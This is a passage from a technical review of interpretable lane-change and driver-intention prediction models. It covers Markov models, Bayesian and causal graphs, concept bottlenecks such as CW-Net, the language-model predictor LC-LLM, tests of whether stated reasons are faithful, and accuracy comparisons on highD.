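| Change left | 0.15 | 0.155 | 0.8 | 0.124 | 43% |
| Change right | 0.05 | 0.057 | 0.1 | 0.006 | 2% |

For a left change, the third column is 0.80 × 0.01 + 0.15 × 0.98 = 0.155. The transitions raise the probability only from 15% to 15.5%, so an engineer can see that almost all of the increase to 43% came from the measurements.

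A second identical reading would raise the probability of a left change to 75%. But at 25 frames a second, consecutive readings are nearly identical, so the second adds little new evidence. The formula treats it as fully new because it assumes that the measurements depend only on the current intention, which Kılınç and colleagues acknowledge is only approximately true.

The double counting can make the model overconfident. In the team's tests, the simpler version's probability of a lane change was off by 9.3 percentage points on average. A correction fitted on separate data reduced this to 3.6 points, but the test data appear to have been balanced, so a planner would still have to adjust the result for how rare lane changes are. The standard version also uses only the last 0.4 seconds of data and gives each intention a starting probability of one third, which makes a lane change twice as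 likely as lane keeping before any evidence.

The nine transition probabilities are easy to read, so the model's transparency depends mostly on where the likelihoods come from. The team tried two sources. One is a Gaussian mixture, which describes the typical measurements for each intention as a set of bell-shaped distributions. With 16 measurements, each distribution has 16 numbers for its centre and 136 for its spread and correlations. With only the target's own speeds and accelerations, these fall to 4 and 10. The smaller model also had slightly higher average recall across the three classes, at 91.0% against 89.8%. But it has no information about other vehicles, such as a slow lorry ahead, so it can only recognise a lane change from the target's own movement.

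The other source of the likelihood is an ensemble of decision trees, which raised average recall to 94.5%. Each tree is easy to read, but the likelihood comes from adding up the outputs of many. Kılınç and colleagues call their approach explainable and say it avoids a black-box model. That is fair for the small Gaussian version, but the most accurate version depends on an ensemble that is hard to interpret, even though the rest of the model is readable.

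The Gaussian version has another advantage when a neighbour is hidden, because it can leave the missing measurements out of the calculation. The trees need a value for each one. highD records an empty position as a vehicle 250 metres away at the same speed, so filling the gap with that value treats a hidden neighbour as absent. Repeating the last known value worked better, with an average recall of 94.1% against 92.0% when each neighbour was missing 80% of the time.

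### Bayesian networks

A hidden Markov model is a simple kind of Bayesian network, which is a graph of named variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. An engineer can look up the row that applied to find out why the network predicted a lane change. Weidl, in *Data and Artificial Intelligence for higher road safety*, describes such networks for a test vehicle with radar and a stereo camera. The networks recognise following, lane changes and cut-ins from the relative motion of pairs of vehicles.

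The tables soon become too large to read or to fill with reliable data. If seven variables with three values each point to the manoeuvre, its table has 3⁷ = 2,187 rows. To avoid this, designers can limit the number of arrows, assume the variables are independent once the manoeuvre is known, or replace the table with a learned function. Researchers at the University of Alcalá in Spain tried the independence assumption in one model and learned functions in another.

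### From measurements to words

The first Alcalá model, by Manzour, Ballardini and colleagues (2023), in *Vehicle Lane Change Prediction based on Knowledge Graph Embeddings and Bayesian Inference*, predicts lane changes in four steps:

1. It turns seven measurements into words. Sideways speed becomes "moving left", "moving straight" or "moving right", and sideways acceleration gets similar labels. The other five inputs are times to collision with the vehicle ahead and with those ahead and behind in each neighbouring lane. A time of up to 4 seconds is high risk, 4 to 10 seconds is medium risk, and anything else is low risk.
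2. It stores each video frame as a set of three-part facts, such as "638, intention is, left lane change", where 638 is the label for one vehicle in one frame. These facts form a knowledge graph. The 39,304 frames used for training and validation have nine facts each, or 353,736 in total.
3. It learns a list of 100 numbers, called an embedding, for every item and every relation. The method, TransE, adjusts the lists so that subject + relation ≈ object for true facts but not for false ones. The closeness of the fit gives each possible fact a score.
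4. It treats these scores as probabilities and combines them with Bayes' rule:

P(manoeuvre | words) = P(manoeuvre) × P(word 1 | manoeuvre) × … × P(word 7 | manoeuvre) / P(words)

The manoeuvre with the highest result is the prediction.

Labels such as "high risk" make the inputs easy to discuss, but they also remove detail. In the slip-road scene, the ego vehicle is the follower in the neighbouring lane, 32 metres behind the target and closing at 8 metres per second. Its time to collision is therefore 4 seconds, which counts as high risk. An eighth of a second earlier, the gap was 33 metres and the risk was medium. A car 5 metres behind the target at the same speed would be low risk because it is not closing. Manzour and colleagues point out that a very close vehicle ahead is dangerous even when it is pulling away, since it may brake, yet it counts as low risk under their thresholds.

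The multiplication in step 4 assumes that the seven words are independent once the manoeuvre is known. Sideways speed and sideways acceleration are not independent, so the model can count the same movement twice.

The embeddings are a bigger obstacle to reading the model, because every probability in the formula comes from them. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022), a survey, notes that TransE cannot model relations that link one item to many. This graph depends on such a relation, which links a single item called "vehicle" to every frame. If subject + relation equalled object exactly, all 39,304 frames would have the same 100 numbers, whatever the traffic around them. Training therefore produces only approximate fits, and nothing guarantees that the resulting scores match real frequencies.

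The model's accuracy depends heavily on this hidden step. In the paper, replacing TransE with another embedding method, ComplEx, while keeping the same facts and training settings, lowered the F1 score three seconds before the lane change from 93.6% to 12%. A model that always predicted a right lane change would also score 12% on that test set, so ComplEx may have been giving the same answer every time. An engineer who read only the words and Bayes' rule could not have told which model worked.

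The team could have counted the frequencies instead. For P(high risk ahead | left change), they would divide the number of left changes with a high-risk vehicle ahead by the number of all left changes. With seven inputs, three words per input and three manoeuvres, the full table would have only 63 frequencies and fit on one page. The paper does not compare its embeddings with this table. A buyer should ask for the comparison, because there would be no reason to use the embeddings if the table did as well.

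A later version has 12 inputs, including the target's lane and its distance from the lane marking. Manzour, Elias and colleagues (2025) ran this type of predictor on real hardware with automatic braking. Manzour, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used it in simulated merges in *Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction*.

### Graphs that only describe the scene

Other knowledge graphs for driving make no prediction. *A Semantic Knowledge Graph Construction Pipeline for Vehicle Intention Prediction in nuScenes* (Nowara, Manzour and Elias, 2026) uses fixed thresholds to label each road user's motion, position and collision risk relative to the ego vehicle. In one example, a car 19 metres ahead with a time to collision of 2.97 seconds is labelled high risk. Over the next three frames, half a second apart, the label stays high, drops to medium and then disappears.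 It disappears because the closing speed has fallen below 0.1 metres per second, although the car is only 15.6 metres ahead. An auditor can trace every label, and the removal of this one, to a rule.

*nuScenes Knowledge Graph* (Mlodzian, Sun and colleagues, 2023) presents a more detailed graph, which records lanes, crossings, stop areas and which vehicle is following which. One of its relations means "reach the next lane by crossing a single solid line", and the designers kept such illegal moves because drivers sometimes make them. But they prepared the graph as input for graph neural networks, which are black boxes. If such a network misclassified a merge, the graph would help an engineer rule out a wrong scene description as the cause, but not find the fault in the network.

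### A learned causal graph

In June 2026, Manzour and colleagues in the Alcalá group published a model that drops the independence assumption. They described each highD frame with 47 named variables, again in words. These cover the target's motion, its lane and speed limit, the positions of its neighbours, their gaps and relative speeds, and the density of traffic. The manoeuvre is the 48th variable. In the model, an arrow from one variable to another means the first influences the second, and the arrows cannot form a loop.

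A graph with 48 variables has 48 × 47 = 2,256 possible arrows. Before training, the team ruled out those that made no sense. The manoeuvre lies in the future, so it cannot influence any of the 47 inputs. Traffic density cannot cause rush hour. Time to collision cannot cause the gap, because it is calculated from the gap. The team consulted a large language model about some of these directions but made the final decisions themselves. They did not force any arrow into the graph, so training determined which permitted arrows to include.

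An existing method called DECI learned the graph and the relationships together. It represents every variable as

variable = f(variables that point to it, noise)

where f is a neural network. The noise stands for whatever the named variables leave out. If the gap is small and the target is faster than the car ahead, for example, the function might give a 72% chance that the time to collision is critical, 20% that it calls for caution and 8% that it is safe.

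*Deep End-to-end Causal Inference* (2022), which introduced DECI, shows that the method recovers the true graph if certain conditions hold and there is enough data. Such methods generally need the variables to include every important shared cause. A driver who wants the next exit may slow down and then move right, so the destination affects both the relative speed and the manoeuvre, but the graph cannot include it because highD does not record where drivers are going.

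In the published part of the graph, rush hour affects traffic density, which affects the gap and the vehicles' speeds. The speeds lead to relative speed, and the gap and relative speed lead to time to collision, which points to the manoeuvre. Some of these sensible-looking links are true by definition, because relative speed and time to collision are calculated from the variables that point to them. With the reverse arrows forbidden, training could only find these links or miss them, so they provide little evidence about how drivers behave.

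### Changing a variable inside the model

The graph lets the team estimate the effect of setting a variable to a chosen value, which they call an intervention. This estimate can differ from what happens in recorded cases with that value. Suppose half of all traffic is dense, but 80% of critical times to collision occur in dense traffic. When the time to collision is critical, drivers move left in 30% of cases in dense traffic, where there is little room, and in 60% of cases in light traffic. Among the recorded critical cases, the share of left changes is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 60% = 36%. Setting the time to collision to critical everywhere leaves half the traffic dense, so the share becomes 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 60% = 45%.

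To explain a prediction, the model measures how much each observed value raises the probability of the next item in the chain:

lift = P(outcome | set variable to its observed value) − P(outcome)

Manzour and colleagues illustrate this with assumed numbers. Setting the time to collision with the vehicle ahead to critical raises the probability of a left lane change from 0.24 to 0.43, so the critical time counts as a direct reason for the manoeuvre. The next step is to explain why the time is critical. Setting the target's relative speed to "much faster" raises the probability of a critical time from 0.18 to 0.62. The full explanation is that the target will probably move left because the time to collision is critical, which is because the target is much faster than the vehicle ahead. The method also explains why other manoeuvres are unlikely. For example, being in the rightmost lane lowers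 the probability of a right lane change from 0.28 to 0.08.

A large rise in probability early in the chain can still have a small effect on the manoeuvre. The time to collision is critical with probability 0.18, and a left change then has probability 0.43. Since the overall probability of a left change is 0.24, it must be about 0.20 when the time is not critical, because 0.18 × 0.43 + 0.82 × 0.20 = 0.24. If relative speed affects the manoeuvre only through time to collision, setting it to "much faster" raises the probability of a critical time by 44 percentage points, to 0.62, but raises the probability of a left change by only 10 points, to 0.62 × 0.43 + 0.38 × 0.20 = 0.34.

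Setting time to collision directly can also create physically impossible cases. An intervention cuts the arrows into the variable, so the gap and relative speed stay the same. A car 100 metres behind another at the same speed could therefore be assigned a critical time to collision, which is impossible. No recording contains such a case, so the neural network has to extrapolate. Changing the gap or one vehicle's speed and letting the time to collision follow would make more sense.

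### Three refutation tests

The team then checked several effects measured on the real data. They grouped left and right changes together, because their software could test only two outcomes. Each test alters the analysis in a different way:

- The placebo test replaces the variable with random values, which should reduce the effect to about zero.
- The random-common-cause test adds an invented variable as a further shared influence, which should leave the effect almost unchanged.
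- The subset test repeats the analysis on 80% of the data, which should also change little.

The figures are changes in the probability of a lane change:

| Change made | Effect | Placebo | Random common cause | 80% subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways speed: centred to moving right | 0.498 | −0.001 | 0.501 | 0.505 |
| Sideways acceleration: neutral to strong right | 0.488 | −0.002 | 0.482 | 0.486 |
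| Time to collision ahead: diverging fast to critical | 0.451 | 0.002 | 0.455 | 0.445 |
| Relative speed of vehicle alongside on the right: much faster to similar | −0.452 | −0.001 | −0.458 | −0.455 |
| Relative speed to vehicle ahead: similar to much faster | 0.379 | 0.000 | 0.377 | 0.370 |

All five effects pass, but Manzour and colleagues say that this does not prove the graph is correct. The first row of the table helps show why. A car that is already moving right has usually begun its lane change, so the movement is part of the manoeuvre rather than the driver's reason for it. When the team moved time zero to before the sideways motion, the effects of sideways speed and acceleration fell to between 0.07 and 0.09.

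The placebo test can show that an association is not due to chance, but a misleading association would also pass it. The invented common cause is random, so it cannot stand in for a real missing one, such as the driver's destination. The subset test is weak if the team drew frames at random, because nearly every vehicle would remain in the sample. A harder test would simulate a hidden cause that affects both time to collision and the manoeuvre, and measure how strong that cause must be to remove the 0.451 effect.

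The effects also come from balanced data, with two lane changes for every case of lane keeping, so a planner could not expect a change of 0.451 on the road. For example, if lane changes made up only 1 in 100 cases on the road, a rise from 40% to 85% in the balanced data would correspond to a rise from about 0.3% to 2.8%.

### How much of the model an engineer can read

The causal graph is useful to an auditor even though its functions are neural networks. Rush hour has no arrow to the manoeuvre, so once the other inputs are known, changing the rush-hour label cannot change the prediction. The graph doesn't show how the direct influences combine, so an engineer can see that the gap and time to collision both matter, but not whether the network responds sensibly when one is safe and the other is critical.

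The missing arrow also weakens the explanations. When the model has all 47 inputs, its prediction depends only on the variables that point directly to the manoeuvre. A chain from rush hour through density to a lane change may describe how the traffic situation arose, but the model uses only the last link to compute its prediction. Even the lift for that link is an average over other traffic conditions, whereas the prediction uses the specific combination present at the time. The chain is therefore closer to a post-hoc explanation than to GRIT's multiplied weights, which are the computation itself.

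The older knowledge-graph model has unreadable embeddings, but it is easier to check in one respect, because an auditor could test every possible input without a solver. The model describes a scene with seven inputs, each taking one of three words, so only 2,187 descriptions are possible. Each prediction took 0.455 seconds on a laptop, which is slow for a moving car, but testing all 2,187 would take only about 17 minutes. The auditor could then search the results for faults, such as a high-risk follower in the left lane making a left lane change more likely.

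If each input in the 12-input version also had three categories, the same check would take nearly three days. It is impossible for the causal model, whose 47 inputs would allow about 140 trillion combinations even with only two categories each. A short list of coarse inputs may therefore be more useful than a learned causal graph to a buyer who wants to verify a predictor. However, coarse inputs lose detail, and the seven-input model cannot distinguish between a follower one second from collision and one four seconds away.

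## Models that state reasons for their predictions

Models built from named variables need other software to measure gaps, speeds and lane positions first. A network that works from camera video receives only pixels, not named quantities like these. Some researchers therefore train such networks to output a reason along with the manoeuvre, usually from a fixed list of phrases. Others use a language model, which can write its reasons as text. In both designs, a stated reason can describe the scene correctly without having influenced the prediction.

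### A fixed list of concepts

A concept bottleneck model predicts a manoeuvre in two stages. A deep network turns the input into scores for a short list of concepts that people have defined and labelled, such as "the traffic light is green". A simple final layer then predicts the manoeuvre using only those scores.

Karuppasamy, Gangisetty and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction*, built such a model for video. It uses a front camera and an eye tracker for the separate task of predicting what the ego vehicle's driver will do. The seven possible manoeuvres are going straight on, turning left or right, changing lane left or right, slowing or stopping, and making a U-turn.

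The team's dataset, DAAD-X, has 1,568 clips of 7 to 15 seconds. For each clip, annotators picked one or more of 17 explanations, such as "ego-vehicle is nearing the intersection", and one of 15 descriptions of where the driver was looking. The supplement to *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction* gives an ambiguity rate below 5% among the ten annotators. But they were justifying manoeuvres they had just watched, so their agreement doesn't show that they found the driver's real reason.

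The model works in four steps:

1. Two encoders turn the front view and the gaze view into tokens, and the model joins the two sets.
2. A merging step groups tokens that are similar in content and close together in space and time. A traffic light that appears in many frames can then become a single token. The main version uses five groups.
3. Each of the 17 explanations has its own small layer, which scores every group and averages the results.
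4. The final layer gives each manoeuvre a weighted sum of the 17 scores.

With seven manoeuvres, the final layer has at most 7 × 17 = 119 weights, which fit on a page, but the encoders have millions, too many for anyone to read.

Training lowers both kinds of error at once:

loss = manoeuvre error + λ × (sum of the 17 explanation errors)

Suppose a model gives the right manoeuvre in a clip a probability of 70%, so the manoeuvre error is 0.36, and the explanation errors add up to 2. With λ at 0.5, the loss is 1.36, most of it from the explanations. Setting λ to 0 reduces the loss to 0.36 and lets the explanation scores take any values that help to predict the manoeuvre.

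The team tried three video networks as the encoder. I3D is a convolutional network, and VideoMAE and MViTv2 are transformers.

| Model | Manoeuvre accuracy | Explanation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| I3D, no bottleneck | 74.78% | – |
| I3D, bottleneck | 74.09% | 25.26% |
| I3D, bottleneck and merging | 73.21% | 28.31% |
| VideoMAE, no bottleneck | 72.50% | – |
| VideoMAE, bottleneck | 67.01% | 24.21% |
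| MViTv2, no bottleneck | 64.03% | – |
| MViTv2, bottleneck and merging | 69.73% | 31.22% |

For I3D, the full method lowers manoeuvre accuracy by 1.57 percentage points. The test set is a tenth of the data, or about 157 clips, so the difference is two or three clips and could easily be due to chance.

The explanations are much less accurate. Explanation accuracy almost certainly counts a clip as right only if all 17 answers are right, because one version of the model scores 0% on it while getting some individual explanations right. On a more lenient measure, an F1 score that pools all the individual explanations, the full I3D model still scores only 44%. The plain average of the 17 separate F1 scores is 24%, so the model does worst on rare explanations. For example, "nearing an intersection and traffic light is green" occurs only seven times with going straight on, six times with a left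 turn and twice with a right turn.

The explanations also depend heavily on the eye tracker. Explanation accuracy was 8.77% without the gaze view and about 26% with the best method of including it. A version built for target vehicles would not have this gaze data.

### How a concept score can carry something else

A concept bottleneck is supposed to guarantee that the predicted manoeuvre follows from the concepts. Leakage undermines this guarantee because a concept's score then carries information other than what its label means.

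Take the concept "nearing an intersection", which is true before both left and right turns. Suppose the network learns to give it a score of 2 before left turns and 4 before right turns. As probabilities these are 88% and 98%, so an engineer sees a confident "yes" both times. The final layer can then compute

preference for left over right = 3 − score

which is +1 before left turns and −1 before right turns. The model has predicted the direction from a concept that contains no information about direction. Its stated reason is true, and the final layer really did use that score, but the reason doesn't explain why the model chose left.

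The model that Karuppasamy and colleagues built is open to this, because its final layer reads the 17 scores as continuous numbers and not as yes or no. Their tests of different values of λ, all with I3D and merging, give some idea of whether leakage happens:

| λ | Manoeuvre accuracy | Explanation accuracy | Explanation F1, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.14% | 0% | 8.65% |
| 0.01 | 71.07% | 0.71% | 12.95% |
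| 0.1 | 74.28% | 5.71% | 14.48% |
| 0.5 | 73.21% | 28.31% | 44.06% |
| 1 | 70.35% | 30.00% | 46.40% |

When λ is 0, nothing ties the 17 scores to their labels, but the model still predicts the manoeuvre almost as well as the full version. This shows that 17 numbers with no assigned meaning can carry enough information to predict the manoeuvre, so training can easily produce a model that doesn't rely on the concepts. Strictly, this isn't leakage, which occurs when scores carry information beyond the concepts they are meant to represent, because these scores aren't tied to any concepts.

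Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 triples the pooled F1 score for explanations but lowers manoeuvre accuracy by one point. If the model inferred the manoeuvre from the meaning of the explanations, such a large gain in their accuracy should have improved its manoeuvre predictions. In another test, the team shuffled the video frames, and MViTv2's explanation accuracy fell further than its manoeuvre accuracy.

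These results make leakage likely, but they could have other causes. At λ = 0.5, the model must have got the manoeuvre right and at least one explanation wrong in at least 44.9% of clips (73.21 minus 28.31). Many of those errors may not matter, because one of the 17 explanations, "a left turn coming ahead", almost names the manoeuvre. A model that gets it right can miss several others and still predict the manoeuvre. At λ = 0.1, the explanation scores may contain the right information but fall on the wrong side of the yes/no cut-off.

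Two further tests would help to settle it, but Karuppasamy and colleagues ran neither. An auditor could round every score to 0 or 1 before the final layer. In the invented example, both turns would then get a score of 1, and the final layer could no longer distinguish them. The auditor could also train a separate final layer on the annotators' labels alone. If those labels predicted the manoeuvre in only 60% of clips, a bottleneck model with 73% accuracy would have to be using other information as well. High accuracy from the labels alone would be less conclusive, because the annotators chose them to fit the manoeuvre.

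Training the final layer only on human labels would also solve the problem, because the layer would never learn to use hidden signals in the scores. But the explanations are so inaccurate that this layer would probably predict the manoeuvre less well.

Newer bottlenecks show more of what happens over time. *Concepts in Motion*, which covers video in general rather than driving, describes a model that tracks each concept separately through a clip, so people can see when the concept appeared and how its pattern affected the result. An auditor could use this to check whether "vehicle ahead is slowing" appeared before or after the prediction. A concept's score could still carry hidden information.

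### Concepts that steer a real car

The best-known concept bottleneck in driving is CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network), from MIT and Motional. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that *Nature* published the study, by Kenny and colleagues, on 2 September 2026. The study found a planner choosing paths that would have hit a cyclist. CW-Net is inserted into the middle of an existing planner. The developers trained it on 130 million driving scenes to recognise concepts and to copy the original planner's decisions. In the 2024 version of the paper, its driving performance was within 1% of the original planner's.

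The developers call CW-Net's explanations causally faithful. Tomov (2026) writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the final stage acts only on the concepts, so if the car brakes, a concept triggered it. This is an advantage over post-hoc explanations, but it guarantees only that the car acted on a concept's score, and the score may not match the concept it is named after. In the 2024 version, the concepts had an average F1 score of only 0.31, which is hard to reconcile with MIT News's statement that the large dataset lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately. If the score for "close to cyclist" is high when no cyclist is there, the planner will still act on it, and an engineer will look for the wrong cause.

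One road test shows how a false reading can still be useful. The car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the cause, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. CW-Net's display read "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no such vehicle. The reading may well have been a faithful account of why the car stopped, which is more valuable for debugging than an accurate description of the road. Removing the cone ruled out the driver's explanation but did not confirm the one on the display. To confirm it, an engineer could set the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero and see whether the planner then kept the car moving.

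The guarantee does not cover a case in the study where the display read "close to vehicle", because the team used a variant of CW-Net whose concepts do not determine the driving. They also dropped a fourth case because its explanation proved to be wrong. That explanation had still swayed participants, so people evidently could not tell a wrong explanation from a right one by reading it.

### A language model that predicts lane changes

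In *LC-LLM*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to predict lane changes from highD's motorway recordings. They started from Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, and trained a small set of added weights while keeping the original ones fixed.

A program first turns each traffic scene into text. The text gives the number of lanes, the target vehicle's lane, type and speed, its positions over the last two seconds, and the type, speed and distance of the nearest vehicle in each of eight directions. In one published example, a lorry travelling at 87 km/h is 21 metres ahead of the target. In the lane to the left, one car is 26 metres ahead at 125 km/h and another is 13 metres behind at 121 km/h.

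The model first outputs a list of "notable features": the vehicle ahead is a slower truck that blocks the way, the left front is free, and the vehicle to the right front is also slower. It then outputs a "potential behavior", to change left and overtake. Finally, it predicts a left lane change and the target's position one, two, three and four seconds later.

This sounds like a driver thinking aloud, but the model learned the wording from a program. Peng and colleagues generated the reasons in the training data with fixed rules:

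- A sideways speed above 1.5 km/h counts as significant lateral movement.
- Acceleration above 0.4 metres per second squared is notable.
- A position ahead, to the left front or to the right front is "free" if the vehicle there is faster than the target, and "blocked" if it is slower.
- A truck within 100 metres ahead is notable.

Most of these reasons can be worked out from the text of the scene alone, but others depend on what happened next. The program gives "the target is a truck" as a reason only if the target goes on to change right, since trucks normally keep to the right-hand lane. A left change that fits no other rule gets the label "irregular left lane change". So the model learned from reasons that the program had picked to suit a known outcome. On the road the model has to predict the outcome, and when it writes that the target is a truck, it has probably already predicted a right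 lane change, so the reason would follow from the prediction.

The rules also leave out the vehicles behind, and in the published example one of these may matter a great deal. The model forecasts that the target will move 25 metres in the first second, so it is travelling at about 91 km/h. The car 13 metres behind in the left lane is 30 km/h faster and will draw level in about a second and a half. In the forecast, the target barely moves sideways for two seconds and then crosses to the left, just after that car has passed. A human driver would surely mention the car. The model may have used it to time the lane change, but couldn't include it in its stated reasons, because the reasons in its training examples never included vehicles behind.

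Peng and colleagues scored the model's reasons by comparing them by hand with the rule-generated ones in 100 test scenes. They took off 10 points for each notable feature that was wrong, missing or added, and 50 for a wrong potential behaviour. The average score was 97.2 out of 100. The model therefore lost 280 points in total, which means at most five wrong behaviours, so it reproduced the rule-generated reasons closely. They present the score as a measure of interpretability, but it only shows that the model has learned the rules. A model that first chose the manoeuvre in some unknown way and then filled in the matching phrases could score just as well.

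There is some evidence that the stated reasons affect the predictions. Adding reasons to the training reduced the error of the trajectory forecasts, and the model writes its reasons before its answer, so the answer can depend on them. But the improvement could come from the extra training examples of what matters in traffic, even if the model's predictions don't depend on the reasons it writes.

The paper also credits the language model's common sense, but its own results make this doubtful. Without the lane-change training, Llama 2 had an average F1 score of 0.21, worse than guessing among three balanced classes, so nearly all of the predictive skill came from the highD examples.

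Nor could this version have run in a car. It took 26.72 seconds to process 32 scenes, compared with 0.014 seconds for a transformer.

### Newer driving models that reason in words

Later models take video as input instead of a text description of the scene. *Distilling What and Why* (Artham, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), from the same Hyderabad institute as DAAD-X, uses video-language models to predict both what a driver will do and why. One of these, Video-LLaMA, joins an image encoder to a version of Llama 2. The reasons are no longer limited to a list of 17 phrases, but these models lack the small final layer that was the only part of the bottleneck model an engineer could read.

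Companies are also investing in this approach. NVIDIA's system, described earlier, uses a reasoning model to propose trajectories alongside a classical stack. On 8 September 2026, Motional (2026) released nuReasoning, a dataset built around reasoning and rare situations, which it says is meant to help vehicles master "human-like reasoning". Six days earlier, Tomov, an engineer at Motional, had contrasted CW-Net with natural-language explanations, which are understandable but "may not be accurate".

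The two statements are compatible because written reasons may improve a model's driving, by teaching it what to look for, even if they don't accurately explain any particular decision. A supplier can therefore have good grounds for training on them even if an auditor should not rely on them. It becomes a problem when a supplier presents fluent reasons as evidence that its model is transparent.

### Testing whether a stated reason is faithful

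The basic test is to change the stated cause and see whether the prediction moves. In the lane-change example, the model says that the lorry ahead is slower than the target. An auditor could raise the lorry's speed from 87 to 110 km/h, leave the rest of the text alone and run the model again. There are four possible results:

| Prediction of a left change | Stated reason | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
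| Becomes less likely | No longer says "blocked" | The lorry mattered, as stated |
| Stays the same | No longer says "blocked" | The reason describes the scene, but the prediction rests on something else |
| Becomes less likely | Still says "blocked" | The lorry mattered, but the model writes its reasons separately |
| Stays the same | Still says "blocked" | The model is ignoring the lorry's speed |

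The second result is the main concern for LC-LLM, because its training rewards correct descriptions of the scene whether or not its predictions depend on them.

One scene proves little, so the auditor needs to test many and compare the stated cause with a vehicle the model did not mention. Suppose that changing the stated cause alters the prediction in 70 of 100 scenes, while a change of similar size to the unmentioned vehicle alters it in 60. The stated reasons would then be only slightly better than an arbitrary choice of vehicle at identifying what affects the prediction.

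A faithful reason can also fail the test if another cause is enough to produce the same prediction. If the target vehicle is behind a slow lorry and already drifting left, either fact may be enough for the model to predict a lane change, and speeding up the lorry would then leave the prediction unchanged. As with the two pedestrians in the CausalAgents example, the auditor has to change the causes together as well as one at a time. The edited scenes should also be realistic, since a lorry at 200 km/h would only test how the model responds to unrealistic input.

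Peng and colleagues came close to running such a test. They created 240 dangerous scenes by varying one neighbouring vehicle's speed in steps of 10 km/h and its distance in steps of 10 metres. In one example, a vehicle to the right front brakes hard as the target moves right. They report that the model performed well and show some examples. They could have used the same scenes to find the distance at which the prediction changed and whether the stated reason changed at the same point.

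With a language model, an auditor can edit the reason as well as the scene. The auditor leaves the scene unchanged, replaces "ahead is blocked" with "ahead is free" in the model's answer, and lets the model continue. If the prediction stays the same, the model was not relying on what it had written. For LC-LLM, the auditor would first have to delete the line on potential behaviour, because that line already contains "change to the left lane" and editing it would change the prediction for a trivial reason.

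The equivalent edit to a concept bottleneck is easy but shows less. The final layer is a weighted sum, so anyone with its weights can calculate what happens if "traffic light is green" goes from yes to no. That calculation doesn't show whether the concept's score responds to the light in the video. To test this, the auditor has to change the video, as Gagvani and colleagues did when they turned green lights red with an image editor. The auditor then checks that the right concept changes, that the others mostly stay the same and that the predicted manoeuvre changes accordingly. If the prediction changes but the traffic-light concept doesn't, information about the light is reaching the prediction through another concept's score.

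## Measuring what transparency costs in accuracy

A model whose explanations pass these tests may still predict less accurately than a black box, and many engineers expect it to. Bellone and colleagues argue that decision trees and rule-based systems may handle the nuances of real traffic poorly, which is partly why they recommend hybrids, but their position paper offers no measurements. Rudin denies that readable models are generally less accurate, arguing that most datasets allow many good models.

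### The Rashomon argument

Very different models often fit the same data about equally well. Let L* be the lowest error that any model in some large family can reach. The Rashomon set contains every model f in that family with

error(f) ≤ L* + ε

where ε is the extra error the user is willing to accept. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Rudin argues that when this set is large, it probably includes a model that people can read. In the COMPAS case, a few rules about age, sex and prior offences predict re-arrest about as well as the proprietary score.

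The set tends to be large when outcomes are noisy. Suppose 100 vehicles have identical recorded speeds and gaps, but 75 of the drivers stay in lane and 25 move right to reach an exit that isn't in the recording. Any model has to make the same prediction for all 100, so none can be right about more than 75. A large transformer and a one-line rule that predicts "keep lane" both reach that limit.

This makes a good simple model likely, but not certain. The argument suits structured inputs better than raw video, where a change in a lorry's position or lighting alters thousands of pixel values, which no short formula over pixels could handle. Even if a good simple model exists, someone has to find it. GRIT's tree-building algorithm never changes a test once it has picked it, so it can miss a better tree of the same size.

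The main weakness for a safety case is that ε limits only the average error. If dangerous merges make up 1% of the data, a model could get every one of them wrong and lose only one percentage point of accuracy.

### Comparisons within a single study

GRIT roughly matched an LSTM at two junctions and fell slightly behind it at the Frankenberg junction and the roundabout. Brewitt and colleagues tested both models on the same recordings, but each junction had only one test recording, typically 20 minutes long, so a slight gap might not reappear in another. The LSTM also received only the target vehicle's own track, while GRIT had features for the lane and other vehicles as well. With the same information, the LSTM might have outperformed GRIT by more.

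A second deep model in that test, built on the published trajectory predictor PRECOG, was much less accurate than GRIT until the vehicle had almost reached its exit. Accuracy therefore differed more between the two deep models than between the tree-based GRIT and the LSTM.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction*, compared an LSTM with boosted trees, a type of decision-tree ensemble. They also built a hybrid that feeds the LSTM's output into the trees. They split the data by location. The macro F1 scores were:

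| Dataset and horizon | Boosted trees | LSTM | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| highD, 1 s | 93.6% | 92.4% | 95.6% |
| highD, 2 s | 87.1% | 89.2% | 91.2% |
| highD, 3 s | 78.2% | 81.2% | 83.5% |
| exiD, 1 s | 90.0% | 77.0% | 92.5% |
| exiD, 2 s | 80.8% | 70.0% | 82.0% |
| exiD, 3 s | 71.3% | 58.4% | 76.1% |

On plain motorway, the LSTM starts to outperform the trees as the prediction horizon grows. Around slip roads, the trees lead by 11 to 13 points, but they were given ready-made safety measures such as time to collision, while the LSTM received only the vehicle tracks. The hybrid beats the trees by 1 to 5 points, which is a reasonable estimate of how much the learned history adds to the named features.

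But the table is better evidence about deep learning than about transparency, since not being deep doesn't make boosted trees readable. Shi and colleagues credit their hybrid with the interpretability of trees, yet many of its inputs are unnamed numbers from the LSTM.

### What the 2025 comparison adds

De Cristofaro and colleagues compared three black boxes on highD: an LSTM, a transformer and a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for short patterns in the track. They included no readable model. Kılınç and colleagues later set the transformer's scores beside those of their hidden Markov model. The table gives accuracy for the best version of each network, with two seconds of history, and for the two versions of the Markov model:

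| Lane change due within | LSTM | CNN | Transformer | Markov model, Gaussian | Markov model, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 94.4% | 97.0% | 96.7% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| 4 s | 89.6% | 91.2% | 92.5% | 91.7% | 95.2% |
| 5 s | 81.0% | 86.0% | 87.8% | 80.0% | 91.8% |
| 6 s | 78.5% | 81.4% | 83.9% | 80.6% | 89.2% |

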